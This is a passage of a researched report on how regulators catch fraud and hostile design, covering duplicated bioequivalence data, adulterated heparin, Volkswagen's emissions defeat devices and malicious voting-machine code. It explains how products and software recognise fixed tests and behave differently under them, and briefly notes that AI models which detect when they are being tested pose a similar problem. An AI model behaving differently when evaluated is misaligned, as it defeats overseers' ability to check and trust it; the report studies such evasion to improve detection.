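It is hard to decide when two people's curves are too similar. Among 4,950 pairs, a few will resemble each other by chance, and how many depends on the drug. FDA has acknowledged, in a passage that Schütz quotes, that there are no practical guidelines on how similar two profiles can be and still count as valid. It has started a project to replace the single score in DABERS with machine learning.

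*Evaluation of Incurred Subject Period Re-analysis (ISPR) as a Tool* (Fuglsang, Dogra and Sharma, 2024) proposes a more direct way to set a threshold. The laboratory would re-measure some volunteers' complete sets of samples. Because the repeats come from the same blood, they indicate how closely a true duplicate matches its original, and reviewers could compare suspicious pairs with them. In the paper's tests, duplicates matched more closely than other pairs. The paper calls the method a moderate first step and does not offer it as a formal test. A formal test is needed because duplicated profiles have already led regulators to retract hundreds of marketing authorisations.

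Statisticians who look for fraud in ordinary clinical trials have met the same obstacle. A published trial usually includes a table comparing the groups at the start. In *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, Proschan and Shaw (2020) confirmed that it is extremely hard to prove such a table inconsistent with chance without knowing how the listed characteristics correlate. They offer their own method as a way to flag trials for further investigation.

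These methods work best against people who do not understand what real data look like. *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables* describes researchers who invented trials and, to satisfy peer reviewers, made their groups so similar that the similarity later exposed them. A more careful fabricator would include a natural amount of variation. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* warns that invented patient data can be statistically plausible and trigger no automatic alarm.

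Schütz calls the contest with contract firms an arms race. A firm may manipulate data in a way that the software misses or that its developers did not expect. Schütz recommends that sponsors run similar programs on a contractor's data before submitting the data. A dishonest contractor could also run such programs and keep only the results that pass. In Ohlbe's forum thread *Ooops ! They did it again* (2025), Schütz added that when a firm closes after a scandal, its staff find work at another firm and know what to avoid.

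The comparisons across studies are harder to prepare for, because FDA holds data that no contract firm can see. A firm can look up how the original drug usually behaves, but it cannot check its numbers against every other company's application.

### Raptim Research

FDA based its most recent public case on a comparison of this kind. Raptim Research, a contract firm in Navi Mumbai, India, ran *in vitro permeation tests*, in which a laboratory applies a drug to pieces of donated human skin and measures over time how much passes through. Each donor's skin provided 20 pieces, ten for the generic and ten for the original.

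FDA inspected Raptim in April 2023 and later analysed its data. In a letter to the firm, FDA (2025) described two studies for different sponsors, carried out about a month apart. Eight donors in one had curves that nearly matched those of eight different donors in the other. A second pair of studies, also for different sponsors, had the same problem. It appeared to FDA that Raptim had reused or re-measured skin samples whose results it already knew and recorded them under other donors.

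Raptim replied that well-controlled conditions can produce very similar curves. FDA pointed out that skin samples from the same donor had given widely varying results, as expected, so it made little sense for samples from different donors in different studies to match. The published research that Raptim cited dealt with averages, which vary less than individual curves. Raptim also disputed that the curves were nearly identical. But most of the differences between matching points were under 20%, and under Raptim's own procedures, a repeat measurement of the same sample passed if it came within 20% of the first.

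The firm then said that one of the studies still showed bioequivalence without 14 similar curves, and that neither its records nor an outside audit had revealed any reuse of samples. FDA did not accept either argument, because dropping suspect data does not explain how they arose, and the agency would not expect a laboratory to write down how it falsified its results.

In March 2025, almost two years after the inspection, FDA concluded that Raptim had created falsified data and rejected all of its laboratory skin studies and other *in vitro* work. FDA's concern about the studies in volunteers was that the firm had discarded valid results and kept repeating measurements until it got the results it wanted. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Identifies Data Quality and Study Conduct Concerns With Raptim Research* (2025) notes that FDA did not allege falsification in those studies and reviews them case by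 case.

FDA (2025) gave companies whose approved drugs relied on the rejected studies 30 days to choose between repeating the studies elsewhere and asking the agency to withdraw the approval. It also changed the rating of certain generics to BX. The agency had found nothing to indicate that drugs approved based on Raptim's studies were unsafe or ineffective.

Neither sponsor could have found the match between studies in its own data. Citeline's *US FDA's Cavazzoni To Manufacturers* reported that FDA advised sponsors to look for profiles that are "too similar, or the same as the next one". A sponsor can do that within a study it has paid for, but only the regulator and the contract firm can compare studies done for competing companies.

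Ren lists six contract firms that FDA has named publicly over data integrity since 2011, five of them in India. Raptim is the latest, and FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* still had no newer entry in September 2026.

### Measuring the plasma again

*Reanalysis of Plasma Samples Collected from a CRO Reveals Possible Patterns* (2025) describes how FDA re-tested samples from a study of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. A contract research organisation had tested 20 mg tablets for a generic application, and FDA suspected that someone had substituted or manipulated samples from the later group of volunteers so that a failing study would pass. Investigators collected 2,392 plasma samples from the firm's clinical site. FDA's laboratory developed and validated its own method for measuring rivaroxaban in plasma and used it to analyse the samples.

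The comparison with the firm's results suggested that someone had altered the volume of plasma used in the original analysis, probably to make the ratio for peak concentration appear lower. A sudden drop in the ratio halfway through a study looks much the same whether someone has exchanged the samples or changed how much of them the laboratory used, but testing the plasma left in storage can help to distinguish the two.

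The paper's summary includes neither the firm's name nor the outcome of the application. FDA published no new notice about a contract firm in the eleven months after the paper came out. But its notices concern problems across multiple studies, so a finding about a single study might not lead to a notice.

The new measurements are clearly better evidence than a statistical screen. With them, FDA did not have to decide how strange the data from an honest study can look, or rely on the firm's notebooks and explanations. They would also expose a fabricator who invented natural-looking numbers, if the stored plasma did not match those numbers.

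Re-testing depends on the samples being genuine. After FDA rejected Panexcell's and Synchron's studies, some clients proposed sending the stored samples to another laboratory. Tampal reported that FDA refused because the firms had created false data and nobody could verify what was in their freezers. If a firm had replaced the plasma itself, a second laboratory might confirm the false result. FDA had been more willing to accept re-testing in earlier cases. Cui (2022), in *Data Integrity and Data Quality in Application Submissions*, describes two in which it did so, even though one involved widespread falsification of dates and times in laboratory records.

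Re-testing is also slow. At roughly 2,000 samples per study, checking 100 suspect studies would require 200,000 measurements, and FDA would need a validated method for each drug. It makes more sense to screen studies with statistics and re-test only the most doubtful ones. Fabricated data that pass the screen may then never be re-tested, but FDA could reduce that risk by also re-testing a few studies chosen at random.

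### When the data are true

Both checks can catch false data, but a hostile designer may not need to falsify any. If a generic delivered the right amount of its active drug to the blood and caused harm in some other way, the volunteers' drug-concentration curves would look natural and FDA's measurements of the stored plasma would agree with the firm's.

Bioequivalence studies are based on the assumption that equal levels of a drug in the blood mean equal effects, so they do not test for other kinds of harm. FDA's method for rivaroxaban measured only rivaroxaban, which was enough to check the firm's figures. The laboratory could in principle test stored samples for something else later, if someone gave it a reason to.

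## Adulterated heparin, 2007–2008: a test that measured the wrong thing

Heparin is a blood thinner that manufacturers extract mostly from pig intestines. Doctors have used it since the 1930s to prevent clots, for example during heart surgery and kidney dialysis, and millions of Americans receive it each year. In 2007 and 2008, many of them received heparin mixed with a cheaper substance. The adulterated batches could pass the official potency test, so a company could report its results truthfully and still sell a harmful product.

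### Why potency stood in for purity

Heparin is hard to define chemically because it is a mixture of many similar chains of different lengths, and its make-up varies with the species, the tissue and even the individual animal. Regulators therefore controlled its quality mainly by testing its effect. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* (Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues, 2019) describes the old check as a simple clotting test that compared a sample's blood-thinning activity with that of a known reference. In the United States, this test was part of the standard set by the United States Pharmacopeia (USP), which writes quality requirements for medicines.

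Devlin and colleagues identify the flaw in this approach, which rested on the assumptions that the sample was pure heparin and that a contaminated sample would be weaker and fail. If a fifth of a batch is inert filler, the batch has only four-fifths of the expected potency. But if the filler itself slows clotting, it makes up some or all of the shortfall, and the clotting test cannot show which substance is slowing the clotting.

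The minimum potency required may also have been too low. Brazil's standard required 140 units of activity per milligram until 2009, although heparin from pigs typically had about 200. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* (Mendes, Meneghetti and colleagues, 2019) reports that adulterated samples were weaker than pure heparin in a clotting test. A stricter minimum might have caught some of these batches even without a new kind of test.

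Inspections did not make up for the weak test. More than half of American heparin came from Chinese raw material, which thousands of small farms and workshops extracted from pig intestines. Dealers mixed their output into larger lots before selling it to manufacturers. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), FDA inspected no Chinese heparin firms in the 20 months before the crisis.

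### Reactions in the dialysis unit

On 4 January 2008, two children at St. Louis Children's Hospital had life-threatening reactions during dialysis. Their eyes, lips and tongues swelled and their blood pressure fell. Washington University's *Drama in the Dialysis Unit* recounts that Alexis Elward, an infectious disease specialist, suspected a chemical because the reaction seemed to start as soon as the blood reached the dialysis machine's tubing. Hospital records showed two similar incidents the previous November.

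Elward's team posted warnings on mailing lists for dialysis units and alerted FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The hospital moved its dialysis clinic, replaced the equipment and changed its heparin supplier. Dozens of calls and emails soon came from other centres with similar cases. CDC reported that the known causes of such reactions in dialysis patients were unlikely to explain the outbreak.

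CDC then compared 21 dialysis facilities that had reported reactions with 23 that had not. All 21 had used Baxter's heparin, but only one of the 23 had, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the study. CDC could therefore identify the suspect product without knowing what was wrong with it.

Baxter recalled nine lots on 17 January and soon wanted to recall almost all of its heparin. But Baxter supplied about half of the American market, and FDA could not yet tell good lots from bad. The agency delayed the wider recall for three weeks, until 29 February, while it made sure the other large supplier could make up the shortfall. Meanwhile, it advised doctors who had only Baxter's heparin to use the lowest necessary dose, give it slowly and watch patients closely.

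### Identifying the substance

FDA lacked the instruments and expertise to identify the contaminant on its own, so it turned to five outside scientists. Their laboratories and FDA's used several methods that measure a substance's structure or physical properties instead of its effect on clotting. By late February they could tell contaminated heparin from clean. FDA published the screening methods on 6 March and named the contaminant on 17 March, ten weeks after the reactions in St. Louis. The contaminant was chemically related to heparin and also slowed clotting.

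Some of this help came from people with an interest in the outcome. Two of the five scientists were paid consultants to firms associated with the contaminated heparin. One of them had also co-founded a company that assigned about 30 employees to the work while its own heparin product awaited an FDA decision. GAO criticised FDA for failing to consider these conflicts beforehand. FDA replied that there had been no time and that its staff could judge the findings themselves. Other research groups later confirmed the identification, which is better reassurance than FDA's reply.

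Manufacturers then tested samples they had kept from earlier batches and found the substance in heparin from as early as May 2006. It had been in the supply for about 20 months before the St. Louis team raised the alarm.

### How many people it harmed

Published death counts differ widely. Vilanova, Vairo and colleagues (2019), in *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs*, give 81 deaths and 785 reports of serious reactions. Devlin and colleagues give more than 100 deaths in North America alone, and Lima, Rudd and colleagues (2011), in *A New Approach for Heparin Standardization*, give at least 149 in the United States. The review *Heparin Mimetics* reports 246 recorded deaths among patients receiving heparin at the time, which the contamination "potentially" caused.

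None of these figures is a count of proven poisonings. FDA examined 94 reports of deaths and judged only three to be "probable or likely" results of heparin, and even for those three it did not know whether the heparin was contaminated. Many of the patients were already very ill, and only 13 of the 94 reports gave a lot number. Still, the increase in reports is hard to explain without contamination. FDA received reports of 176 adverse events from February 2008, compared with 13 from February 2007.

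The reports may also have missed less striking harm. *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery* (Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2014) compared 220 patients who had heart surgery at a St. Louis hospital during the contamination with 918 similar patients from other years. Serious complications, such as stroke or pneumonia, affected 20.9% of the first group and 12.0% of the second. More patients in the first group also died (5.9% against 3.5%), but that difference could be due to chance. The study covers only one hospital, which had not recorded which patients received which lot. If its result is right, surgeons could easily have overlooked the effect, because pneumonia after heart surgery is not unusual.

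Most people who received the adulterated heparin had no obvious reaction. *Complement C1 Esterase Inhibitor Levels Linked to Infections* contrasts the millions of contaminated doses that suppliers probably distributed with the hundreds of reactions that doctors reported. At least ten countries found the contaminant in their heparin, but only the United States and Germany saw a rise in reactions. Monitoring patients after approval eventually exposed the problem, but it might never have done so in the countries that saw no rise.

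### Deliberate, but probably for money

Lima and colleagues explain that investigators concluded the contamination was deliberate because the substance does not occur naturally. An accidental impurity would more likely have come from the pig or been left over from processing. Mendes and colleagues found foreign material in 17 of 19 batches of crude heparin and 8 of 12 finished batches, and concluded that someone had added it before the heparin was refined.

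FDA's investigators believed that Chinese makers of crude heparin had added more and more of the contaminant to cut costs, but they could not prove it. China denied that the contamination had happened there and refused to let FDA conduct a criminal investigation in the country. FDA never found the source. GAO calls this kind of conduct *economic adulteration*, the use of a substitute or additive to make a product cheaper to produce or seem more valuable.

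BioCentury's *Analytics behind the times* (2009) says that whoever was responsible knew the substance would pass the standard tests. No culprit has been identified, so this is an inference from the result, though a plausible one.

The case falls between fraud and hostile design. The deception was in the product, not in false records as at Ranbaxy. A manufacturer that bought adulterated material in good faith and ran the required potency test would have had nothing to hide from an auditor.

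Unlike a hostile designer, the adulterators apparently wanted only to sell heparin, and injuries to patients threatened their sales. FDA put seven establishments linked to the contamination on an import alert, which let it detain their heparin without examining it, and the establishments appeared to stop shipping to the United States. The profit motive also made the substance easier to find once laboratories measured structure, because dilution saves money only if the seller uses a lot of filler. The contaminated finished batches that Mendes and colleagues analysed contained between 3.7% and 25.2% foreign material.

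### From activity to identity

The new American standard requires manufacturers to show both that a sample is heparin and that it works like heparin. *The US regulatory and pharmacopeia response to the global heparin contamination crisis* (Szajek, Chess and colleagues, 2016) describes how USP revised the standard in three stages. The first, in 2008, took only three months and added two identity tests. The later stages replaced one of these, changed the potency test and added a check on the size of the molecules, so the standard now has four tests that measure different properties.

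| Test | What it measures | In the standard since |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear magnetic resonance | The chains' building blocks and how they are linked | 2008 |
| Chromatography | Electric charge, which helps to separate heparin from similar substances | 2009 |
| New potency test | Blood-thinning activity that works through heparin's own mechanism | 2009 |
| Molecular weight | The range of chain lengths | 2014 |

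Chemists call such tests *orthogonal* because each measures a different property, so one may detect what another misses. More clotting tests would have added little, because they would all have responded to the same activity. The new potency test is also more specific than the old one. It measures heparin's effect on two clotting factors separately, and the ratio of the two results must be between 0.9 and 1.1.

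USP had to make the tests practical for ordinary factories. A full magnetic resonance analysis of heparin requires a highly trained specialist, so USP's experts designed a shorter version. The operator looks for five groups of signals that heparin should produce and checks several regions where genuine heparin produces none. To set the limits on chain length, 21 laboratories in eight countries measured 122 samples.

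Baxter's recall and the screening of imports were probably the main reasons the spike in reactions ended, although Szajek and colleagues credit the new standard. FDA found that reports had returned to their earlier level by April 2008, after the recall. The standard's lasting benefit is that it makes the same adulteration much harder to repeat.

### Tests aimed at the last contaminant

*Quantitative Analysis of Impurities in Unfractionated Heparin of Bovine Origin* (Workman and Carrick, 2020) notes that the American standard now includes a test for the absence of the 2008 adulterant. Devlin and colleagues criticise this focus, arguing that the established methods work to prevent a repeat of the earlier problem but may protect poorly against a different contaminant. Several of the newer detection methods depend on how the 2008 adulterant interacts with heparin, so they could not detect anything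 else.

Szajek and colleagues, who include FDA and USP scientists, asked whether other contaminants could get past the new tests and answered, "We do not think so." They acknowledged that medicines that depend on a potency test still carry more risk than synthetic drugs, whose structure chemists can establish directly. The criticism seems fair for the test that looks only for the 2008 adulterant, but less so for the standard as a whole, because an unexpected signal in a region that should be empty is a warning whatever produced it.

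Another proposal was to test for the harmful effect itself. Researchers found that the adulterant set off a reaction in blood that can cause a sudden drop in blood pressure, and they reproduced the drop in pigs. HealthDay's *Heparin Contaminant Activates Contact System* reported that they suggested screening heparin for this reaction, which would also detect related contaminants that act in the same way. The screening would not detect a contaminant that caused harm in a different way.

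Devlin and colleagues favour comparing each batch with a library of genuine samples. A laboratory records the spectrum of each of many accepted heparins, which is the pattern of light it absorbs or signals it gives off. A statistical method called *principal component analysis* then reduces each spectrum to a few numbers that capture most of the variation between samples. When these numbers are plotted, genuine heparins form a cluster. A new batch that falls outside the cluster needs a closer look, and the laboratory can spot it without knowing what the contaminant is.

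Lima and colleagues tried this with ultraviolet light, which needs only standard laboratory equipment. Two numbers per sample captured 99.5% of the variation among eight heparins and cleanly separated the four pure samples from the four contaminated ones. They proposed comparing samples against a database of standard heparins as a cheap first screen to decide which need the full set of tests. Eight samples are far too few to show how often the screen would raise false alarms.

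A general screen is also less sensitive than a targeted one. An early library based on magnetic resonance could detect the 2008 adulterant at about 3% of a sample, whereas the chromatography test in the standard can detect 0.1%. Analysts can make the software more sensitive by training it on known contaminants, but that again focuses the screen on past cases. The result isn't a plain pass or fail either, so someone has to decide how much deviation to accept. The library must also contain only genuine heparin. One compiled in 2007 from batches that had passed the official tests could have included adulterated heparin as an example of the genuine product.

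Vilanova and colleagues, a research group in Rio de Janeiro, had been analysing most of the heparin sold in Brazil since 2002. Their routine comparisons showed that two of the five brands came from cattle. Doctors used all five interchangeably, although cattle heparin has about half the potency of pig heparin by weight. In 2008 the group also found the adulterant in heparin used at its own hospital, where no patients had shown the typical reactions. In laboratory tests, the contaminant from these batches did not set off the harmful reaction in blood, so a screen for that reaction would have passed batches that structural analysis showed were not pure heparin.

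These comparisons are possible because decades of genuine heparin batches serve as a reference. A new medicine has no such history, and its reference sample comes from the sponsor. If a hostile designer had built the harm into the medicine, an identity test would only confirm that each batch matched the harmful original.

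## Volkswagen's diesel cars: a product that recognised the test

From 2008 to 2015 Volkswagen sold more than half a million diesel cars in the United States that met the pollution limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. Their software detected when a car was going through the official test. As with the adulterated heparin, the test results were genuine but misleading. Unlike the old heparin test, which measured the wrong property, the car test measured the right pollutant, but under conditions that Volkswagen could predict.

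### How a car earned its certificate

Before selling a model in the United States, a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Like a drug sponsor, it runs the required tests itself and submits the results. *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018), an audit by the agency's own Office of Inspector General, describes the procedure. The car drives on a *chassis dynamometer*, a set of rollers that imitates the resistance of a road, while instruments analyse the exhaust. In the oldest test, the Federal Test Procedure, the driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds for 1,874 seconds (about half an hour). The EPA later added four more driving cycles, for highway speeds, aggressive driving, hot weather and cold weather. Federal regulations specify all five in detail.

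EPA repeats the tests on some models in its own laboratory before it issues a certificate. Since 2004, manufacturers have also had to test privately owned cars at around 10,000 and 50,000 miles. EPA tests cars in use too, but only a few dozen a year, according to Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*. Both of these later checks put the car back on the rollers and run it through the standard test cycles.

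Manufacturers must also tell EPA about any part of the design that senses conditions such as temperature or speed and adjusts the emission controls in response. Many of these features are legitimate, such as those that protect the engine from damage. A *defeat device* is one that weakens the controls in normal driving without a legal justification. EPA does not assume that every defeat device is fraudulent, since engineers can create one by making a poor design decision or misunderstanding how the parts interact.

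### One setting for the test, another for the road

Volkswagen could not meet the limit for nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and respiratory illness. For cars from model year 2007 onwards, EPA cut the permitted amount by more than 90%, to an average of 0.07 grams per mile, and made no exception for diesels. Reducing a diesel's nitrogen oxides often increases its soot or fuel consumption. *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off*, from the European campaign group T&E, says that Volkswagen delayed its new American diesels from 2007 to 2009 because they failed the limits. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reported that the cars Volkswagen then launched had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests.

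The software could recognise the test because the test was always the same. It monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure, according to EPA's list, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. EPA said these inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". When the readings matched the test, the software turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving it made them much less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Weakening the controls could reduce fuel use, improve performance, and save Volkswagen money on warranty claims.

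EPA could not have discovered this by repeating Volkswagen's tests, because the cars would have passed again. The emissions data were true. Volkswagen deceived EPA through the way it designed the cars and by not disclosing the software.

### Three cars on real roads

The study that exposed the cars was meant to show that diesels built for the stricter American rules were clean. Researchers at the European Commission had found that diesel cars in Europe emitted four to seven times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, and the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, suspected that European tests were too weak. John German, who worked on the study for ICCT, said in the University of Michigan's *The LSA Alum Who Exposed Volkswagen* that "we didn't set out to show that VW was doing something wrong."

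ICCT commissioned West Virginia University to do the work for about $69,000. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*, recall that they first planned to test in West Virginia and Florida, but moved to southern California to find suitable cars. There they could also use the certification laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state regulator. They tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. ICCT had chosen a Mercedes as one of the three cars, but the rental agency sold it before testing began. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the university's researchers, told an audience that serendipity had played a major role.

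*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team fitted three cars with portable instruments that sampled the exhaust during driving. The team drove each car on five routes: a Los Angeles highway, the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road. It also drove the Passat from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, a trip of nearly 4,000 km. CARB's laboratory tested the two Volkswagens on the standard cycle.

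| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the five routes |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | About 40% of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

The Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. The team could rule out several innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code, and the team had checked the portable instruments against CARB's laboratory equipment. The laboratory test includes a cold start, which normally raises emissions, whereas the road drives began with a warm engine. Both Volkswagens passed the Federal Test Procedure in the laboratory but exceeded the emissions limit on a downtown Los Angeles route that followed nearly the same streets engineers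 had used decades earlier to develop that test.

Still, the study did not prove fraud. Diesels often emit more when they work hard, as the BMW did on the mountain road, and the Passat stayed within the limit on flat highway under cruise control. Thompson and colleagues did not name the cars or accuse anyone, and limited their conclusions to the three vehicles. Yacobucci infers from the BMW's results that Volkswagen could have met the standard. Those results show that a diesel could meet it in most driving, but not that a manufacturer could do so in a car sold at the price of a Jetta.

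### From a puzzling result to an admission

ICCT sent the results to CARB, EPA and Volkswagen in May 2014. Volkswagen disputed them, blamed a software problem, and in December announced a voluntary recall to fix it. In May 2015 CARB tested some of the repaired cars and found that their emissions had fallen but still exceeded the limit.

The re-test mattered because Volkswagen's explanation had been plausible. If an ordinary software fault had caused the high emissions, the repair should have removed them. CARB could check this on the same models with the same instruments, without first working out what the software did.

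On 3 September 2015, after both agencies had demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained defeat devices. EPA issued a notice of violation on 18 September, sixteen months after the university finished its report. The notice covered about 482,000 cars with 2.0-litre engines, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

The regulators then looked at Volkswagen's larger diesels. CARB (2015) told the company in a letter on 2 November that it had run new screening tests on an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg in addition to the standard cycles. The same day, EPA issued a second notice for 3.0-litre cars that emitted up to nine times the limit. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that Volkswagen soon conceded that all its American 3.0-litre diesels since 2009 had a defeat device, which brought the total to about 590,000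 cars. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. ICCT's *Ten Years After Dieselgate* puts the scandal's full cost to Volkswagen at more than $34 billion.

### Why the test stayed predictable

EPA had known about defeat devices for more than forty years. It warned manufacturers in 1972 that it would refuse to certify cars that had them, and it brought its first cases in 1973. Volkswagen failed to disclose two devices on about 25,000 cars of that model year, and settled for $120,000. In 1998 seven makers of heavy diesel engines agreed to pay more than $1 billion in a case much like Volkswagen's later diesel case. Their software let trucks pass the federal test but emit up to three times the limit on the highway.

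EPA responded to such cases mainly by tightening its disclosure rules. Over the years it also expanded the single driving cycle of 1972 to five. The new cycles were closer to real driving, but manufacturers knew them in advance too, so a company that could make a car recognise one cycle could learn to make it recognise the others. EPA already required on-road checks of heavy trucks, as Thompson and colleagues noted in 2014, but not of cars.

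Regulators have good reasons to use a fixed test. They need a procedure they can repeat exactly to hold every car to the same standard, as German pointed out, but this repeatability also made the cheating possible. Manufacturers have to run the test themselves, so they need to know it while they design the car. A company could also fairly object to losing its certificate over a harder drive than its competitor's.

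EPA told the Inspector General that it had missed the fraud because diesels were a tiny share of American cars and did not seem to justify special attention, Volkswagen had hidden the software, and the agency had relied entirely on standard test cycles. Outside experts agreed that there had been no clear warning sign. They had also assumed that the risk of heavy penalties and a ruined reputation would deter a large company. German had thought the same after the truck settlement.

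Roadside instruments in Colorado, which measure the exhaust of passing cars, had recorded unusual emissions from Volkswagens before the university's study. EPA made little use of such data because there was a great deal of it and its quality was uncertain. Analysts noticed the anomalies only when they went back to the data later.

T&E says European regulators received the same information as their American counterparts and did not investigate. Carmakers in Europe could choose which national authority certified their cars, and they paid that authority for the service. According to *Manipulating vehicle emissions*, a European Parliament inquiry blamed both weak tests and a failure to enforce the law.

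### Tests that manufacturers cannot rehearse

A week after the first notice of violation, EPA told manufacturers that it might test any car under any conditions that drivers could reasonably expect to meet. In what it calls *special testing*, the agency varies the standard test cycles, invents new ones and takes cars onto the road with portable instruments. The Inspector General recommended that EPA explain the general approach to manufacturers without revealing the methods.

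Special testing avoids much of the unfairness of a secret exam because the fixed cycles remain the basis for certification. A surprise test only has to reveal a gap that the manufacturer must then explain. It also checks outcomes directly, by measuring what leaves the exhaust whatever the software does. EPA soon found problems at other companies, and in January 2017 it accused Fiat Chrysler of using an illegal defeat device in diesel Jeeps and Ram trucks.

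The Inspector General judged the new checks effective in 2018, but found that EPA had no written procedures for them and might abandon them when money was short. Staff numbers had not grown since 2012, although there were more applications to review and more cars on the road. In 2025 ICCT's president described a "wholesale retrenchment" of American environmental policy. That remark was about policy in general, but it makes the Inspector General's concern harder to dismiss.

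The European Union made on-road testing part of the approval process, and the requirement has covered all new cars since 2019. Member states must also carry out a minimum number of independent checks each year. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) reports that diesels now emit almost as little nitrogen oxide as petrol cars, and credits the on-road tests. The Swedish Transport Agency's *In-Service Conformity Report 2025* covers 79 cars already in use, of which 77 passed. One of the two failures was an extreme outlier that the agency was still investigating. The European Commission's research centre, the JRC, found no violations in its standard laboratory and on-road tests in 2023, though one car failed a durability test.

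High pass rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because Volkswagen's cars also did very well on the official tests of their day. Measurements from ordinary traffic are more informative and less reassuring. The ICCT reports that some diesels certified to the strictest standards still emit two to four times the limit. It also estimates that 16 million older diesels with suspicious emissions remain in use in Europe.

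A test can also mislead without a defeat device. T&E's *10 years after Dieselgate* reports that plug-in hybrids emit almost five times as much carbon dioxide in real use as in official tests, because people drive them on the battery less than the tests assume. Making such a test unpredictable would do little unless the test also became more like ordinary driving.

Courts are still deciding what counts as cheating. In July 2026 the High Court in London ruled on 20 sample cars from five manufacturers (Duane Morris, *Dieselgate England*, 2026). The claimants had argued that a car's emissions should barely differ inside and outside the test. The court instead required proof that the manufacturer intended the car to behave differently when it recognised the test. It found devices that met this standard in Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën cars but none in the Ford, Renault and Nissan samples. Appeals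 are likely. A rule based on intention is harder to enforce than one based on measured emissions, and would be especially awkward to apply if the designer were an AI system.

### How far the comparison with medicines goes

Volkswagen came closer to hostile design than Ranbaxy did, because its engineers shaped the product itself around tests they knew. They did it for money and accepted the pollution as a side effect. Tests of drugs are often just as predictable, because regulators publish what they expect and sponsors design their own trials. Trials also differ from ordinary care, since doctors select the patients and watch them closely for a limited time. AI models that detect when someone is testing them present a similar problem.

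The remedy also works well for laboratory tests of medicines. A regulator can buy a medicine from a pharmacy and test it with a method it has not announced, without risk to patients. The FDA's own tests of Ranbaxy's Sotret came close to this.

Medicines cannot be tested in people the way the West Virginia team tested cars. The team could drive a car anywhere at little risk, and it needed only three cars and $69,000 to find the problem. It could also test the same Jetta on the rollers and on the road and compare the results. A regulator cannot give a medicine to unsuspecting people in unannounced conditions. Volunteers must know what they are agreeing to, and a large trial costs far more than a road test. For a medicine, the equivalent of a road test is ordinary use after approval, when any harm falls on patients.

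The investigators also knew to measure nitrogen oxides, the regulated pollutant. Instruments for detecting them already existed, so the team only had to change where the car was driven. A regulator reviewing a hostile designer's medicine might not know what to look for.

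## Voting machines: rules written on the assumption that software may be malicious

After the Volkswagen case, EPA added tests that carmakers could not rehearse. The people who write American standards for voting machines instead gave up on proving that a machine's software is not malicious, and now require systems whose results officials can check without trusting the software.

The change began with the disputed presidential election of 2000. Congress paid the states to replace their old equipment, and many bought *direct-recording electronic machines*, which show the ballot on a touch screen and store each vote in memory. The original machines produced no paper ballots, so in a recount officials could only read the same memory again.

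*Requiring Software Independence in VVSG 2007* (2006), a discussion draft by staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), concluded that nobody could make such machines secure in practice. NIST is a federal agency that advises on voting standards. Its staff wrote that they did not know how to write testable requirements for making the machines secure.

### What testing and inspection can find

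Officials can test a voting machine by casting a known set of votes and checking its totals. This reveals many mistakes, such as a wrongly programmed ballot, but not all. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, mention a system that was supposed to hold 10,000 votes but held only 3,000. A test with a few hundred votes would not have revealed this. The system lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to rerun part of the election.

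Inspecting the code is no more conclusive, because there is so much of it. Appel and Stark (2020) expect 100 to 1,000 bugs per million lines. An operating system such as Windows 7 has about 50 million lines, so it would have 5,000 to 50,000 bugs, not counting those in the voting program. Only a small portion of these would let an attacker take over the machine, but an attacker needs only one of them.

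Malicious code is harder to find than a bug because its author can hide it. Election officials sometimes use *parallel testing*, in which they set a few machines aside on election day and cast known votes on them as if in a real election. Rivest (2008) objects in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* that someone could signal to the code whether it is running in a test or a real election. The code could then behave well in the test, as Volkswagen's software did. An inspector who finds a planted flaw during a code review might take it for an honest mistake, since even two transposed characters can create a serious weakness.

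Even if an inspector proved the code correct, officials would still have to show that every machine ran that code throughout the election. They can check that a machine has the certified version installed, but Rivest and Wack point out that this does not show the certified version is free of errors.

NIST's staff considered three common replies to the concern about malicious code in voting systems: nobody had found any, election procedures kept it out, and existing tests would catch it. They answered that the lack of known cases means little if nobody can test a machine for malicious code. They also looked at the stricter methods used for aircraft software, which might produce more reliable machines but would not stop an insider at the manufacturer from adding malicious code. In principle, one dishonest programmer could rig the vote across a whole state, and only four companies had a significant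 share of the American market.

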